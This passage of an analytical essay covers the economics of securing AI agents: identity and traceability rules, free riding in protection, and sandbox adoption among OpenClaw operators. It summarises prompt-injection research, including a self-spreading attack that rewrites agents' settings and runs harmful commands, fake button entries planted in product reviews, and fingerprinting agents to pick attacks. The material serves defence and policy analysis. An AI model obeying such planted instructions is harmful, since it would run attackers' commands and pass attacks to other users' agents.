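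Seven national standards followed in June, covering how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use tools (Li (2026), *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). State television reported in July that the first batch of more than 2,000 traceable identity codes had gone to agents in key industries (央视新闻 (2026), *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*). This shows that the scheme has started, but not whether it has reduced fraud.

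MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that Chinese officials have approved a project to write a mandatory national standard. A July draft revision of China's internet services regulation would require providers to keep checking users' account information and could ban serious offenders from the industry (央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026)). A legal scholar quoted in the 央视新闻 report says the ban is meant to stop offenders from reopening under a new company name. A single platform would struggle to do this because it can expel sellers only from its own site.

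Singapore's regulator has asked firms to limit agents' access to tools and data, keep people accountable for what agents do, test and monitor agents, and inform their users. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts this "bottom-up" approach with China's "top-down" one.

In the US, NIST followed its August post on agent identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST does not enforce its advice. Its identity project leaves out agents from untrusted sources, though Hogan Lovells notes that later versions may include them. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

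### Slow rules, foreign operators and models run at home

Legislation moves slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before agents like today's existed, and in 2025 proposed delaying parts of it. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts are also slow to resolve questions about agents, and do so only after harm has occurred.

General liability law adapts better than detailed regulation because lawmakers don't have to predict the technology. In negligence cases, a defendant can usually be held liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. A Canadian tribunal used existing negligence law to hold Air Canada liable for its chatbot's inaccurate advice. Regulators can also set a goal, such as making every seller traceable, and leave the technical details to standards, which are easier to update.

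Blycha and colleagues would go further by registering each agent to a legally responsible person and having a program check its actions against machine-readable contracts and legislation as the agent works. This could block some unlawful deals before they take effect. But the law often depends on words such as "reasonable", which are hard to express in code. The proposal also still needs a formal threat model and empirical testing.

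Liability is harder to enforce against foreign operators. A British buyer may win a judgment against a seller abroad and never collect it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) notes that countries have no mutual recognition agreements for agent identities. It predicts that countries with strong legal protections will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, splitting the agent economy. A government can still regulate the marketplaces and payment companies that serve its residents, and require a deposit from sellers it can't reach, but honest foreign sellers would have to pay the deposit too.

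An operator can also download an openly released model and run it at home, where no developer can suspend it. He may not need anyone's permission to put a prompt injection on his own website. But to sell a phone that doesn't exist, he still needs somewhere to advertise and a way to receive money. Regulating marketplaces and payments can therefore make some kinds of fraud harder without controlling the model. It does much less against agents that spread malicious text or attack computers directly, so people will still need their own safeguards.

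### Keeping an operator anonymous until a lawful request

Making every operator traceable threatens people who have good reasons to hide their names. He and colleagues describe a Chinese national system that tries to keep a seller anonymous in ordinary trade while allowing the state to find him. In the phone market, it would work like this:

1. The seller proves his identity once, including through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. That service gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number in place of his name.
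2. The Center links the number to his agent's cryptographic key. It issues a credential showing that a verified person is behind the agent.
3. The agent uses the credential to create a fresh proof whenever a service requires one. The marketplace checks and keeps the proof but never learns the seller's name.
4. If the seller commits fraud, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the Ministry's service to reveal whose number it is.

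A thief who broke into one agency would get either names or agents, but not both. Marketplaces would have no names to leak or sell. This improves on a single database, especially for people who mainly fear companies.

It offers much less protection from the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the government can lawfully compel both. No technical control stops an improper request, the system does not notify the person it exposes, and no single body can combine the two agencies' logs to audit a whole trace. The Center can also see which agents share an owner, even though it doesn't know the owner's name.

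He and his colleagues helped build the system, so their candour about its weaknesses is useful, but their paper has no results from real use. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. The law did not then require registration, but services could refuse agents without a credential.

The system might also fail to identify the fraudster. A fraudster could pay someone else to pass the identity check, and that person could then register any number of agents without another check. Even a correct trace by the legal authority would lead to this stand-in, who might have no money and know nothing about the fraud.

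Anonymity also weakens platform enforcement. If the marketplace bans one agent, its owner can register another, and the marketplace can't tell that they share an owner. The Center could block all of the owner's agents at once, but it is supposed to do so only at the formal request of an authorised government agency. The proposal doesn't specify which agencies would qualify or how an owner could appeal.

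Two other designs would give the state less power. With the EU's digital identity wallet, users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. But a dishonest seller could reveal nothing, unless the marketplace refused to deal with sellers who did so. In a threshold system, several independent parties each hold part of a cryptographic key, and nobody can learn a seller's name until enough of them cooperate. He et al. concede that this resists abuse better than their own system. It would also be harder to run, and if the government appointed all the keyholders, their independence would still depend on the government.

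He and colleagues would choose between these designs according to whether companies or the state poses the greater threat to users, and would not use theirs where courts can't restrain the authorities. They decline to say whether China's courts can. They concede that nothing technical stops the government, so users who rely on this system for protection from the state would need to trust China's courts and oversight bodies.

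The buyer can't find out who cheated her unless she persuades the authorities to begin a trace. They may not do so for $240, and the seller would then escape a lawsuit, as Shavell feared. A marketplace could avoid this problem by holding payments until delivery or taking a deposit from each seller. It could then refund her without learning the seller's name, and the authorities could reserve tracing for larger frauds.

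## Free riding: why operators protect their agents too little

Many operators could turn on a sandbox but don't, some because they don't know it exists and others because they find it inconvenient. But even a well-informed operator has a reason to protect its agent too little, because it bears the whole burden of a safeguard while other people get part of the benefit. If the buyer in the phone market stops her agent from passing on a planted instruction, every agent it would have talked to is safer, but their owners won't pay her for it.

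Operators face a similar temptation when they decide how much access to give an agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal company service. Anthropic would have rejected this level of access a year earlier, but it makes the company's developers more productive. Failures have become less likely, but a single failure could now do more damage.

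When that damage falls on outsiders, a firm will grant too much access. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this by multiplying the firm's own expected loss by 1 + e, where e is the ratio of the outsiders' loss to the firm's. Suppose wider access would earn a firm $30,000 a year and raise the chance of a $1 million loss by two percentage points. The firm's expected loss rises by $20,000, so it grants the access. If outsiders would also lose $1 million, e is 1 and the total expected loss rises by $40,000, which is more than the access earns. The firm still grants it unless liability makes it pay for the outsiders' losses too.

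### How separate efforts combine

The amount of free riding depends on how one operator's protection combines with another's. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compared three possibilities. Operator i chooses an effort x_i, which costs c_i per unit, and gains v_i if the shared system works. Its payoff is:

P(F(x))v_i − c_i x_i

Here F combines everyone's efforts into one level of protection, and P is the probability that the system works at that level. Each extra unit of protection raises P by less than the last. F can be the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort, or the largest effort.

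| Protection depends on | Example with agents | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | Operators check listings for scams and add what they find to a shared blocklist | Only the operator with the most to gain per dollar |
| The smallest effort | Several firms' agents hold the same confidential file, and an attacker needs to hijack only one | Everyone, but only as much as the operator with the least to gain per dollar |
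| The largest effort | One thorough analysis of a malicious skill is enough to warn everybody | Only the operator with the most to gain per dollar |

In the blocklist example, a large trading firm might keep checking listings until another hour of checking is no longer worth its cost. By then, an hour is worth even less to everyone else, so they add nothing. This result depends on the model's assumption that the thousandth hour costs no more than the first, and in practice several operators would probably contribute. But the firm with the most to gain may not be able to do the work most cheaply. The marketplace might be able to check every listing for a tenth of the price.

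With the confidential file, nobody free rides in the usual sense, because a careless operator is exposed along with everyone else. However, an operator who already does more than the least careful member gains nothing from extra effort. If each operator expects the others to do nothing, it makes sense to do nothing too, so a group can get stuck with much less protection than every member would prefer.

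Free riding can get worse when operators act in turn. Suppose two operators share a blocklist, and one has slightly more to gain from it. If they choose at the same time, that operator does all the checking. But if it can commit to doing nothing before the other decides, the other has to take over, and will do less checking because it has less to gain. Varian therefore advises having the party with less to gain move first.

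### One blocklist and a hundred operators

To see how large the loss from free riding can be, suppose 100 identical operators share the blocklist, and P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is their total effort. A working blocklist is worth 10 to each operator, and a unit of effort costs 1.

An operator who considers only its own gain stops adding effort when total effort x satisfies 10e^(−x) = 1, so x is ln 10, or about 2.3. The blocklist then fails 10% of the time. Adding operators doesn't lower that rate, because the total has already reached ln 10 and newcomers either add nothing or take over some of the existing work.

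The best total effort, x, depends on the gain to every operator. For n operators, it satisfies 10n × e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln(10n). With 100 operators, x is ln 1000, or about 6.9, and the blocklist fails 0.1% of the time.

| Operators | Failure rate with self-interested operators | Failure rate at the best total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |

At a total effort of ln 10, one more unit would cut the failure rate from 10% to 3.7%. That reduction is worth 63 to the group but only 0.63 to the operator who would have to pay 1 for it, so no one pays.

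A single company that ran all 100 agents would choose ln 1000 without encouragement, since it would keep the whole benefit. This may be one reason large operators invest more in protection. OpenAI, for example, runs its persistent agents with sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and central services. But OpenAI also has far more security expertise than someone running one agent at home, so we can't tell from its example how much the incentive matters.

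With the same numbers, the result is different for the confidential file, where the group's protection depends on the smallest effort. Raising that protection by one unit costs 100, because all 100 operators have to increase their effort. The best effort for each operator is ln 10, which is also what each would choose if they trusted one another to do the same. Forcing every operator to raise its effort to ln 1000 would leave them all worse off, since the extra effort would cost each one 4.6 and gain it only about 1.

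The problem arises when operators gain different amounts from keeping the file safe. Suppose 99 of them still gain 10, but the last gains only 2. That operator stops at ln 2, which raises the whole group's failure rate to 50%. The best level for the group would keep the rate close to 10%.

### Why larger groups often do worse

Operators can also respond to a weak group by looking after themselves. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models a network whose members can each choose between protection, which helps everyone, and self-insurance, which reduces only their own loss. Backups are a form of self-insurance, as is an owner keeping very little money in the account their agent can spend from.

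When a group's protection is the average of everyone's efforts, protection tends to disappear as the group grows. Suppose each operator faces an expected loss of $50, and full protection costs $1. In a group of 100, one operator's full effort raises the average by only a hundredth, which saves that operator 50 cents. The operator would pay for protection only in a group of fewer than 50. Varian's model is less pessimistic. Protection there depends on the sum of efforts, which new members don't dilute, and total effort stays constant as the group grows.

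When a group is only as secure as its least protected member, even a slight doubt about the others can lead members of a large group to give up on protection. If each member has a 1% chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is 63% in a group of 100 and 99% in a group of 500. Members who expect this will stop paying for protection and buy self-insurance instead, if they can afford it. The buyer, for example, might stop relying on the other agents in her group and limit what her own agent can lose.

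Grossklags and colleagues also found that identical members could not settle on any stable level of protection when only the largest effort counts. Each member has a reason to analyse the malicious skill only if no one else has. A small group might solve this by paying one member to do the work, but a large group of strangers would find that hard.

### When a neighbour's weakness lowers the return on protection

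Operators protect their agents too little because others would share the benefit. They may also do so because other operators have done nothing. Kunreuther and Heal studied the second problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003), starting with airlines. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag that another airline failed to screen.

Suppose that two firms' agents share a workspace. Over a year, an attacker has a 40% chance of hijacking an unprotected agent directly. If the neighbouring agent is unprotected, there is also a 30% chance that the attack arrives through it. A hijacking costs the firm $1,000 and can happen only once. Each firm can spend $300 on a filter that stops direct attacks but trusts messages from the other agent. Firm A's expected cost, including the filter, depends on what firm B does:

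| | B buys the filter | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A buys the filter | $300 | $600 |
| A doesn't | $400 | $580 |

If B buys a filter, A should buy one too. If B doesn't, A saves $20 by going without, because an attack may well get in through B anyway. B faces the same choice, so the firms can end up with two filters or none. Both would prefer two, which costs each firm $300 rather than the $580 it costs them to have none, but neither wants to be the only one to pay for a filter. Kunreuther and Heal found that identical parties can end up with either outcome across a wide range of costs and risks.

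More unprotected neighbours make the problem worse. If each has a 30% chance of passing on an attack, A's yearly saving from the filter falls from $400 with no unprotected neighbours to $280 with one, $67 with five and $11 with ten.

This reasoning applies only if the safeguard fails to stop attacks from neighbours. Such failures seem common among agents that work together. For instance, Peters-Gill and colleagues' CaMeL agents leaked applicants' data because one agent trusted another's request. A safeguard that treated messages from a colleague's agent as untrusted would keep its value no matter how careless the colleague was.

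In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply a similar model to AI agents in finance. They find that operators underinvest in prevention when attacks can spread between their agents, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the harm can reach. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. Their numbers are illustrative, so the model supports the direction of the effect but not an estimate of its size.

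### What OpenClaw's operators leave switched off

The best available evidence about what operators do comes from OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers. On an isolated network, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*AgentWorm*, 2026) tested defences against an attack that copies itself from one OpenClaw agent to the next. They then looked at whether operators used the defences that worked.

Written warnings were the weakest defence. Across four models, the attack succeeded 65% of the time without a warning. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. The strongest warning also told the agent never to change its own settings files at an outsider's request. The attack still succeeded 37% of the time, because the warning left the decision to the model, which sometimes followed the attacker's instructions instead.

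OpenClaw's built-in controls don't depend on the model's judgment. The researchers counted an attack as a complete success only if it took hold, ran a harmful command and moved on to another agent.

| Control | Attack took hold | Harmful command ran | Attack spread | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

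Limits on commands look as good as the sandbox in the last column, but they only stop the attack from harming the agent's own machine. The agent still passes the attack to other agents almost as often as before. An operator who cares only about his own computer might be satisfied with this.

The sandbox stopped the attack completely because it is designed to keep the agent from making lasting changes to its own files. The researchers did not try to break out of the sandbox, and OpenClaw warns users that it is "not a perfect security boundary".

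In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected the public OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, none turned on the sandbox and three limited the commands an agent could run. By contrast, 51 (62%) turned on gateway authentication, which controls who can connect to the agent. This keeps strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it doesn't block malicious messages in a conversation the agent has already joined.

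These files are not a representative sample. Many were templates, and only 14 came from active deployments. None of those 14 used a sandbox, but even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. Companies that keep their settings private may also be more careful than people who publish them. But another 36 files were backups of settings that people had used, and none of those turned on the sandbox either, although 29 had gateway authentication. Sandboxes therefore seem to have been rare among the hobbyists and small developers who share their settings.

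### Free riding, friction or ignorance?

Free riding could explain why operators chose authentication over the sandbox, because authentication mostly benefits the owner, whereas the sandbox also benefits every agent that the owner's agent talks to. But the sandbox protects the owner's files and passwords too, so a selfish operator who understood the risk would often want one. Free riding should therefore lead to too few sandboxes, but there were none in the 82 files.

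Poor defaults are a simpler explanation. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* lists "off" as the default setting. Operators therefore get no protection from the sandbox unless they learn about it, decide it is worth having and configure it. People often keep default settings, including ones they would not have chosen.

Safeguards can also be annoying to use. Zhang and colleagues found 14 complaints on GitHub about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One operator went back to an older version, saying that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day. Another complaint was that a security setting had no effect. Other agents have this problem too. Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* tells users of Anthropic's coding agent to turn on the sandbox, set its limits and "fix what it breaks".

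Ignorance probably matters too. The operators who set up authentication had evidently thought about security but picked a control that doesn't stop this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues say OpenClaw's documentation gives the sandbox less prominence than the limits on commands. They also examined 393 community templates for agents' written instructions and found that 216 contained no security advice.

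Defaults, friction and ignorance explain the complete absence of sandboxes better than free riding does. Free riding may still explain why so few operators try to overcome these obstacles. An operator who expects to bear only part of the damage has less reason to read the manual or put up with broken tasks.

The causes also interact, because friction is part of the cost c in Varian's model. In the blocklist example, halving the cost of effort would cut the self-interested failure rate from 10% to 5%, so reducing friction is worthwhile even if free riding is the main problem. But reaching a failure rate of 0.1% this way would require cutting the cost by 99%.

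OpenClaw's developers could separate these causes by turning on the sandbox for a random half of new installations. If most operators left it on, the old default was probably the cause. If many turned it off after a task failed, friction would be the better explanation. Free riding would be more plausible if operators who understood the sandbox and had no trouble using it still turned it off to save a little time or computing power.

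### How many agents need protection?

An attack that spreads between agents can be stopped before every agent has protection. Let R be the average number of agents that one infected agent would infect before someone cleaned it up, if no other agent had protection. If a share s of agents is immune, each infected agent passes the attack to only R(1 − s) others. The outbreak shrinks when this is below 1, which happens when:

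s > 1 − 1/R

If R is 2, half of the agents need protection. If R is 4, three-quarters do.

Zhang and colleagues projected how their attack might spread among 40,000 agents that each contacted five others per round. When owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents per round, R was between 21 and 32, depending on the agents' model. Stopping the spread would then require protecting about 95% to 97% of agents. Persuading operators one at a time is unlikely to reach that share.

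Faster clean-up would lower the threshold considerably. If owners cleaned up half of all infected agents each round, R would fall to between 1.6 and 2.4, and protecting 37% to 58% of agents would be enough. Clean-up alone would not end the outbreak, because without any protection, 37% to 58% of agents would remain infected at any given time. Fewer contacts also help. The attack died out when the researchers combined the faster clean-up with only one contact per round.

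These projections probably overstate the danger, because they assume that agents mix evenly and they use success rates from a test network with no human users. Zhang and colleagues expect real attacks to spread more slowly, because people may notice odd requests, messages from other users may distract the agents, and some platforms would cut off or filter the malicious text. The projections are useful mainly for showing how much the threshold depends on clean-up and contact.

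Voluntary protection may also stall before it reaches the threshold. With R at 21 and no protection, about 95% of agents would be infected at any given time, so each operator would have a strong reason to buy a safeguard. If 90% of agents had protection, about half of the rest would be infected. At 95%, only about 5% of the rest would be, and their operators might reasonably decide not to buy a safeguard. People free ride on other people's vaccinations in the same way.

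Kunreuther and Heal's model gives the opposite result, because there an operator gains more from protection when its neighbours have it too. This applies to a filter that can't stop attacks from neighbours. The filter is more useful when the neighbours are safe, so a few early adopters can lead others to follow. Operators have less reason to add a sandbox that stops attacks from every source once their neighbours are safe, so the last few are the hardest to persuade.

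### A cure that spreads

The threshold assumes that a protected agent only protects itself. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed protected agents that also help others recover. They simulated 128 agents that chatted in pairs and shared images. An attacker had altered one image so that agents would keep choosing to share it and would produce harmful output when they used it. When a protected agent noticed suspicious output, it created a harmless image that other agents were even more likely to choose. This cure then spread from agent to agent, as the attack had.

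Only four of the 128 agents, about 3%, had this ability. In most of the tests, the share of agents infected by the 50th round was 94% or more without these four and about 3% or less with them. Four protected agents were enough, far fewer than the threshold formula would require, because they could change how quickly all the others recovered.

However, around 90% of the agents had been infected at some point. That might be acceptable if an infected agent only says something offensive, but not if it sends a payment or gives away a password, since a later cure can't undo either. More special agents made the outbreak smaller, and with 16 of them the share infected at the peak fell to about 40%.

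Wu and colleagues tested only one environment, in which every agent used the same model and accepted images from the others. The cure exploited the way these agents chose images, so it would need a redesign for agents that work differently. Operators might also object to a stranger changing what their agents remember, even for a good reason, and an attacker could pretend to be offering a cure. A platform would be better suited than an anonymous agent to distribute cures, since operators could agree to them when they joined.

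### Matching the remedy to the problem

Safe defaults are the best response to friction and ignorance, and the only realistic way to protect 95% of the agents that use one program. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies, and its developers could change the default for new ones with a single decision. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving the sandbox on unless the operator turns it off. The change will last only if ordinary tasks work inside the sandbox. A shopping agent, for example, should be able to send messages and make approved payments but not rewrite its own settings.

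Entry standards suit cases where the least careful operator determines everyone's safety. Varian showed that a standard of due care works in these cases, but that making operators pay for the damage does not generally work. Under that standard, an operator is liable to the others only if it took less care than required. This gives each operator a reason to meet the standard and some confidence that the others will. A platform can do something similar by refusing to admit agents that fall short.

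The platform should not set the standard as high as possible. Forcing 100 operators up to the effort that was best for a shared blocklist would have burdened each of them far more than it helped. The platform also has to check compliance, which is difficult because it can't see inside an operator's computer. It could send each new agent a harmless planted instruction and refuse entry if the agent obeyed. Operators could prepare their agents for a test they expected, so the platform would need to vary the test and repeat it after admission.

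Subsidies work well when a few reluctant operators are holding back the rest. In the confidential-file example, the operator with little to gain would lose about 0.8 by raising its effort to the best level for the group. The other 99 would each gain about 2.4, so they could easily compensate it. In the shared workspace, a subsidy of $21 would persuade firm B to buy the filter even if A had none. A would then buy one for its own benefit, and B would have reason to keep paying for its filter after the subsidy ended.

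Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* generalises this idea. It shows how to find the smallest group of participants who, by protecting themselves, would lead everyone else to do the same, and proves that subsidising this group is the cheapest way to get everyone protected. On an agent platform, the group might consist of a few large operators whose agents deal with almost everyone. The subsidy should pay for safeguards that keep attacks from spreading, because operators may already spend too much on ones that merely divert attackers to someone else.

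Central provision is better when operators' efforts add up or when only the largest effort counts, because the work needs to be done only once. In the blocklist example, the marketplace could charge each of the 100 operators 0.07 and pay for the best total effort itself, leaving each operator better off by more than 0.9. It could also analyse a suspicious skill once instead of hoping that one of its members would. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that firms will spend too little on comparing warning signs across organisations, because everyone benefits from the result. It draws this conclusion by analogy from a model of a single defender, so the argument is plausible but not proved.

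Insurers could, in theory, coordinate protection by charging lower premiums to operators who use a sandbox. But according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers have so far struggled to coordinate security spending, which is likely to stay far below the efficient level when each party decides alone. A marketplace can require every operator who trades there to contribute, while an insurer has no power over operators who don't buy a policy.

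## Displacement: when protecting one agent sends the attacker to another

Free riding leads operators to protect their agents too little, but they can also have a reason to protect them too much. If an attacker can see that one agent has a good filter, he may leave it alone and attack another. The filter's owner then avoids a loss that someone else suffers instead.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, distinguishes precautions that a thief can see before he chooses a house, such as bars on the windows, from those he can't, such as a safe inside. Bars may send him to another house, but a safe won't, because he doesn't know about it until he has broken in.

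### Two agents and one attacker

Suppose two buyers' agents each hold $1,000, and an attacker will try to rob one of them this year. Without filters, he picks one at random and takes everything, so each owner expects to lose $500. A filter costs $300 and reduces what he can take to an average of $600. If he can see the filters, he will choose an agent without one. Owner A's expected cost, including the filter, depends on what owner B does:

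| | B buys a filter | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A buys a filter | $600 | $300 |
| A doesn't | $1,000 | $500 |

Whatever B does, A saves money by buying a filter, and the same is true for B. Both therefore buy one, and each expects to pay $600, compared with $500 if neither had a filter.

If the attacker can't see the filters, A's filter doesn't affect whom he attacks. It saves A an average of $200 and costs $300, so neither owner buys one, and both are better off.

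This changes when attacking costs money. If each attempt costs the attacker $700, he will still rob an agent that yields $1,000 but not one that yields $600. Each owner installs a visible filter only to avoid being the easier target, but once both have one, the attacker gives up and each owner pays only $300.

Hidden filters could also stop the attacker, but in a large market nobody would buy them. Suppose there are 100 owners and he attacks half of them. If everyone had a filter, he would earn less than he spent and would stop. But one owner's filter lowers his average takings per attack only from $1,000 to $996, so he continues, and that owner pays $300 for a filter that saves $200 on average.

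### What owners count and what society counts

Shavell's model separates three benefits of a precaution. Theft reduction means the owner loses less when a thief attacks. Diversion means the thief is less likely to choose that owner. Deterrence means fewer thefts overall, because stealing pays less. An owner acting alone ignores deterrence, since one owner's precautions hardly affect what thieves expect to earn.

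| Who decides | Benefits that count |
|---|---|
| One owner, hidden precaution | Theft reduction |
| One owner, visible precaution | Theft reduction and diversion |
| All owners together | Theft reduction and deterrence |
| Society, including thieves | Deterrence |

Let x be what each owner spends, s(x) what a thief takes from a house he enters, and p(x) the chance of a theft when everyone spends x. Owners as a group should keep spending until the last dollar saves them exactly a dollar:

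−p′(x)s(x) − p(x)s′(x) = 1

The first term is deterrence and the second is theft reduction. An owner with a hidden precaution counts only theft reduction, so she spends too little. If the precaution is visible, she still counts theft reduction but replaces deterrence with diversion, the fall in her own risk when she spends more and everyone else's spending stays the same. She then spends too much if diversion is larger than deterrence, and too little if it is smaller.

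The last row of the table looks odd because Shavell treats stolen property as a transfer from victim to thief, so society loses only what owners spend on protection and thieves spend on stealing. This assumption suits a stolen payment better than a deleted file or a leaked medical record, which may harm the victim far more than it benefits the attacker. In those cases, the owners' joint interest is a better guide.

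*Private Security* (Hui-Wen and Png, 1994) found that visible security is more likely to divert crime when the property is valuable or when criminals can easily find other victims. It also found that when one potential victim spends more on security, others do too. In the two-agent example, a filter saves A $200 if B has none and $400 if B has one, so A has more reason to buy a filter once B has one.

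Visible protection is less wasteful than this suggests, for two reasons. First, it can reveal that an owner has something worth stealing. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (2012) shows that owners may therefore buy too little of it, even after accounting for the crime it diverts to others. Second, moving a crime can reduce the harm it does. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that people who would suffer most tend to protect themselves most, so displaced crimes often fall on people who suffer less. A hospital that diverts an attacker to a shopping agent has probably reduced the overall harm, even though the shopper is worse off.

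### A tracker that thieves cannot see

*Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studies LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows whether a car has one.

LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and 12 markets by the end of 1994, so its effect could appear at different times in different cities. The study used data on 57 large American cities from 1981 to 1994, according to the lecture slides *Lojack*.

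*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (NBER, 1997) reports that after the LoJack tracking device was introduced, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Crime was changing quickly in those years, so LoJack may not explain all of these falls. But the researchers estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year, while rates of other crimes hardly changed. That makes it less likely that the estimate reflects a general fall in crime, or that car thieves switched to burglary.

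Five years after LoJack arrived in a city, only about 2% of cars there had it. This was enough because professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a garage that dismantles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of receiving at least one car with a transmitter, and the signal leads the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles, LoJack helped break up 53 such garages.

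A car with LoJack is as likely to be stolen as any other. The owner benefits only because the police recover 95% of stolen cars that have it, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, and usually in better condition. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an extra device could be 15 times its cost. Drivers bought far too few because, by the same estimates, owners received less than 10% of the total benefit.

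In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had LoJack, because Ford installed it in every new car of certain models in four states and its dealers advertised this heavily. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. But thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, so displacement offset 18% of the reduction. Most of the evidence for displacement came from the nearest states.

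There was no clear sign that thieves turned to other car models, although those estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. The likely explanation is that the thieves were supplying parts for particular cars. An attacker who has spent weeks writing an injection for one agent program has a similar reason to look for unprotected copies of that program before starting on another.

### Neighbourhoods that pay for guards together

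Owners can avoid pushing crime onto one another by buying protection jointly, as they do in a business improvement district. Cook and MacDonald studied 30 Los Angeles districts, in which every owner has to contribute. Because the districts began in different years, the researchers could compare crime in each neighbourhood before and after its district began, allowing for trends in the surrounding police division.

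Serious crime fell by about 28 offences a year per neighbourhood, or 11%. Arrests also fell, so the guards had not made more work for the police. Crime fell more in districts that spent more on security, and total crime did not clearly fall in those that spent nothing on it. An extra $10,000 of security spending produced benefits worth roughly 20 times as much.

Crime did not clearly move to nearby neighbourhoods. The 243 nearest each had an estimated four or so fewer crimes a year, a change that was not statistically significant. The margin of error also allows for about 12 more crimes in each, so some displacement could have gone undetected, though not enough to cancel the benefit. The comparison would also miss criminals who moved further away. Cook and MacDonald cite a review of 102 evaluations of similar crime prevention, which found displacement about as often as it found that nearby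 places also became safer. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the direct reduction in crime.

These results suggest that protection does more than move crime around. But displacement may be more common with agents, because a fraudster's agent can reach another marketplace in seconds, while a robber has to travel to another street and learn his way around it.

### What an attacker can see of an agent

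An attacker may be able to identify an agent and infer its weaknesses, even though most in-agent safeguards, such as filters and spending limits, look hidden because they sit on the owner's side. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded how agents clicked, scrolled and paused on Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained a classifier to recognise which of 14 models was in control. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, was 92% for the most recognisable model on shopping tasks and 45% for the least, compared with about 7% for guessing.

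A dishonest shop could use this classifier to choose an attack already known to work on the visitor's model. Adding random delays to an agent's actions made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed agents. The classifier also worked poorly on models absent from its training data, and its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the software connecting the model to the browser. Training on both kinds of software recovered most of the accuracy.

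*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies how to identify an agent product, such as ChatGPT's or Claude's, from traces in its network connection and browser. Identifying the product may reveal its default settings. For example, an attacker who recognises an OpenClaw agent can guess that its sandbox is off. An attacker can detect other protections only by testing them. A seller could discover a spending limit by raising the price until the buyer's agent refuses.

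Owners may also reveal their safeguards deliberately. Shavell notes that a driver with a hidden alarm has a reason to put a sticker on the window, because the sticker sends thieves to other cars. A security badge on an agent's profile would likewise send attackers to other agents. The badge would work only as long as owners without the safeguard couldn't get one, since attackers would otherwise learn to ignore it.

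The closest equivalent to LoJack may be a decoy, a fake server or agent that exists to catch attackers. If attackers can't tell decoys from real targets, every target becomes riskier to attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tests decoy servers that try to make an attacking agent reveal which model it runs on. When the decoys used a prompt injection to do this, every attacking agent recognised the injection, and 12 of 21 concluded that they were in a trap. Attackers that recognise a decoy can avoid it and attack real targets instead.

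### Attackers that try every target

Protecting one agent can divert an attacker to another only if the attacker chooses which agent to target. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require this choice. The attacker posts a product review containing a false entry for the list of buttons that a visiting agent reads. The entry reuses a real button's identifier, so the agent clicks a button the attacker chose. The web agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser were all vulnerable.

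The review reaches every agent that reads the page. If one buyer's agent resists it, the next buyer is in no more danger. The first buyer's safeguard reduces theft and perhaps deters attackers slightly, but it doesn't divert them to someone else, so the argument that she will overspend on it no longer applies.

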